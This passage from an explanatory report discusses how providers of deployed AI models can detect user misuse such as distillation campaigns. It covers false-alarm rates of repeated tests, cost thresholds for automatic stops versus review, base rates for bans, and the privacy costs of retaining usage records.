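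Repeating a test every week quickly raises the chance of a false alarm. In Khilar's later data, a quarter of runs without a campaign produced one within 16 weeks, even though each weekly threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate. The stricter sequential rule described earlier avoids this, but it typically catches a maths campaign in the third week instead of the first. By then, a small model trained on the collected answers had improved by 12.7 percentage points on a maths test, compared with 8.8 after the first week. A provider could use the weekly alarm to start a review and penalise only accounts that also fail the stricter test.

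### Review or automatic stop

Whether to stop an account immediately depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct and what an error would cost. If H is the harm that an immediate stop would prevent and C is the cost of stopping an innocent user, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is correct exceeds

C/(C + H)

Suppose stopping a harmful session would prevent $10,000 of damage. If a short pause costs an innocent customer $10, pausing is worthwhile when more than about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. If suspending the customer's account costs $5,000, at least a third of alarms should be correct. The earlier estimate for Alfano and colleagues' probe was one correct alarm in 60, which would justify the pause but not the suspension.

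A burst of volume alone should therefore usually lead to a review, perhaps with a temporary rate limit. An automatic stop makes more sense when the content or action is also dangerous, the harm would happen before a person could respond, and the provider can easily undo the stop. The ShinyHunters intruders took over one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review the next morning would have come too late. Such stops need a fast detector. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, a probe running on one additional processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. An automatic stop also makes sense when the normal count is zero, as with outside connections from a supposedly isolated test.

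Permanent bans require stronger evidence, and whether a detector can provide it depends on the base rate of misuse. Khilar cites classifiers that ban distillation accounts, often within two hours, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If 20,000 of a million accounts belonged to distillation campaigns and such a classifier caught them all, at least 95% of its bans would be correct. If it were equally accurate at detecting a rarer kind of misuse, one involving only 100 of the million accounts, as few as 9% of its bans might be correct.

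A provider can't tell from an alarm about a whole population which accounts to suspend. Xie lists other responses, including recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending one feature. A provider could also experiment on a suspicious group. Khilar simulated slowing a group at random times and checking whether its work moved to other accounts. This caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but legitimate teams with backup accounts also set off the test 82% to 98% of the time. The slowdowns also harmed innocent users, and the experiment took three months.

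Providers should settle these responses before a monitor raises an alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, where one participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. A review is useful only if the reviewer knows what would justify a stop and has the authority to order one.

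### The privacy cost of long records

Keeping records for longer makes misuse spread over time easier to detect, but it also exposes more about innocent people. Many customers objected to Anthropic's requirement that data from its most capable models be retained for 30 days. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies such as Microsoft had restricted internal use of the models, and that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after their launch.

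How much history a provider needs depends on what it wants to detect. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that anomalous activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". A provider can find bursts within that span without keeping a month of text. Detecting slow growth takes months of data, but that data can be purely numerical. In a year, the example account produces about 21,900 prompts and as many answers. A test on its total needs only 365 daily counts, and a CUSUM needs only a baseline and the latest score. The provider could delete the text after a few days and still run both tests.

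Records of content are harder to reduce. A list of the attack components a user has obtained takes up little space, but it records suspicions about a person, and a court or a thief might one day read it. The list is also incomplete. If experts describe a new attack next year, the provider can't search the text it has already deleted for that attack's components.

Usage numbers can also expose private information. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user. Personal baselines also show an employer how much each employee uses AI and when. Cloudflare plans to sort prompts into categories such as coding and writing. Lu and colleagues expect this to help separate a suspicious rise in spending from a normal one, but they say it will also make employees' personal use visible.
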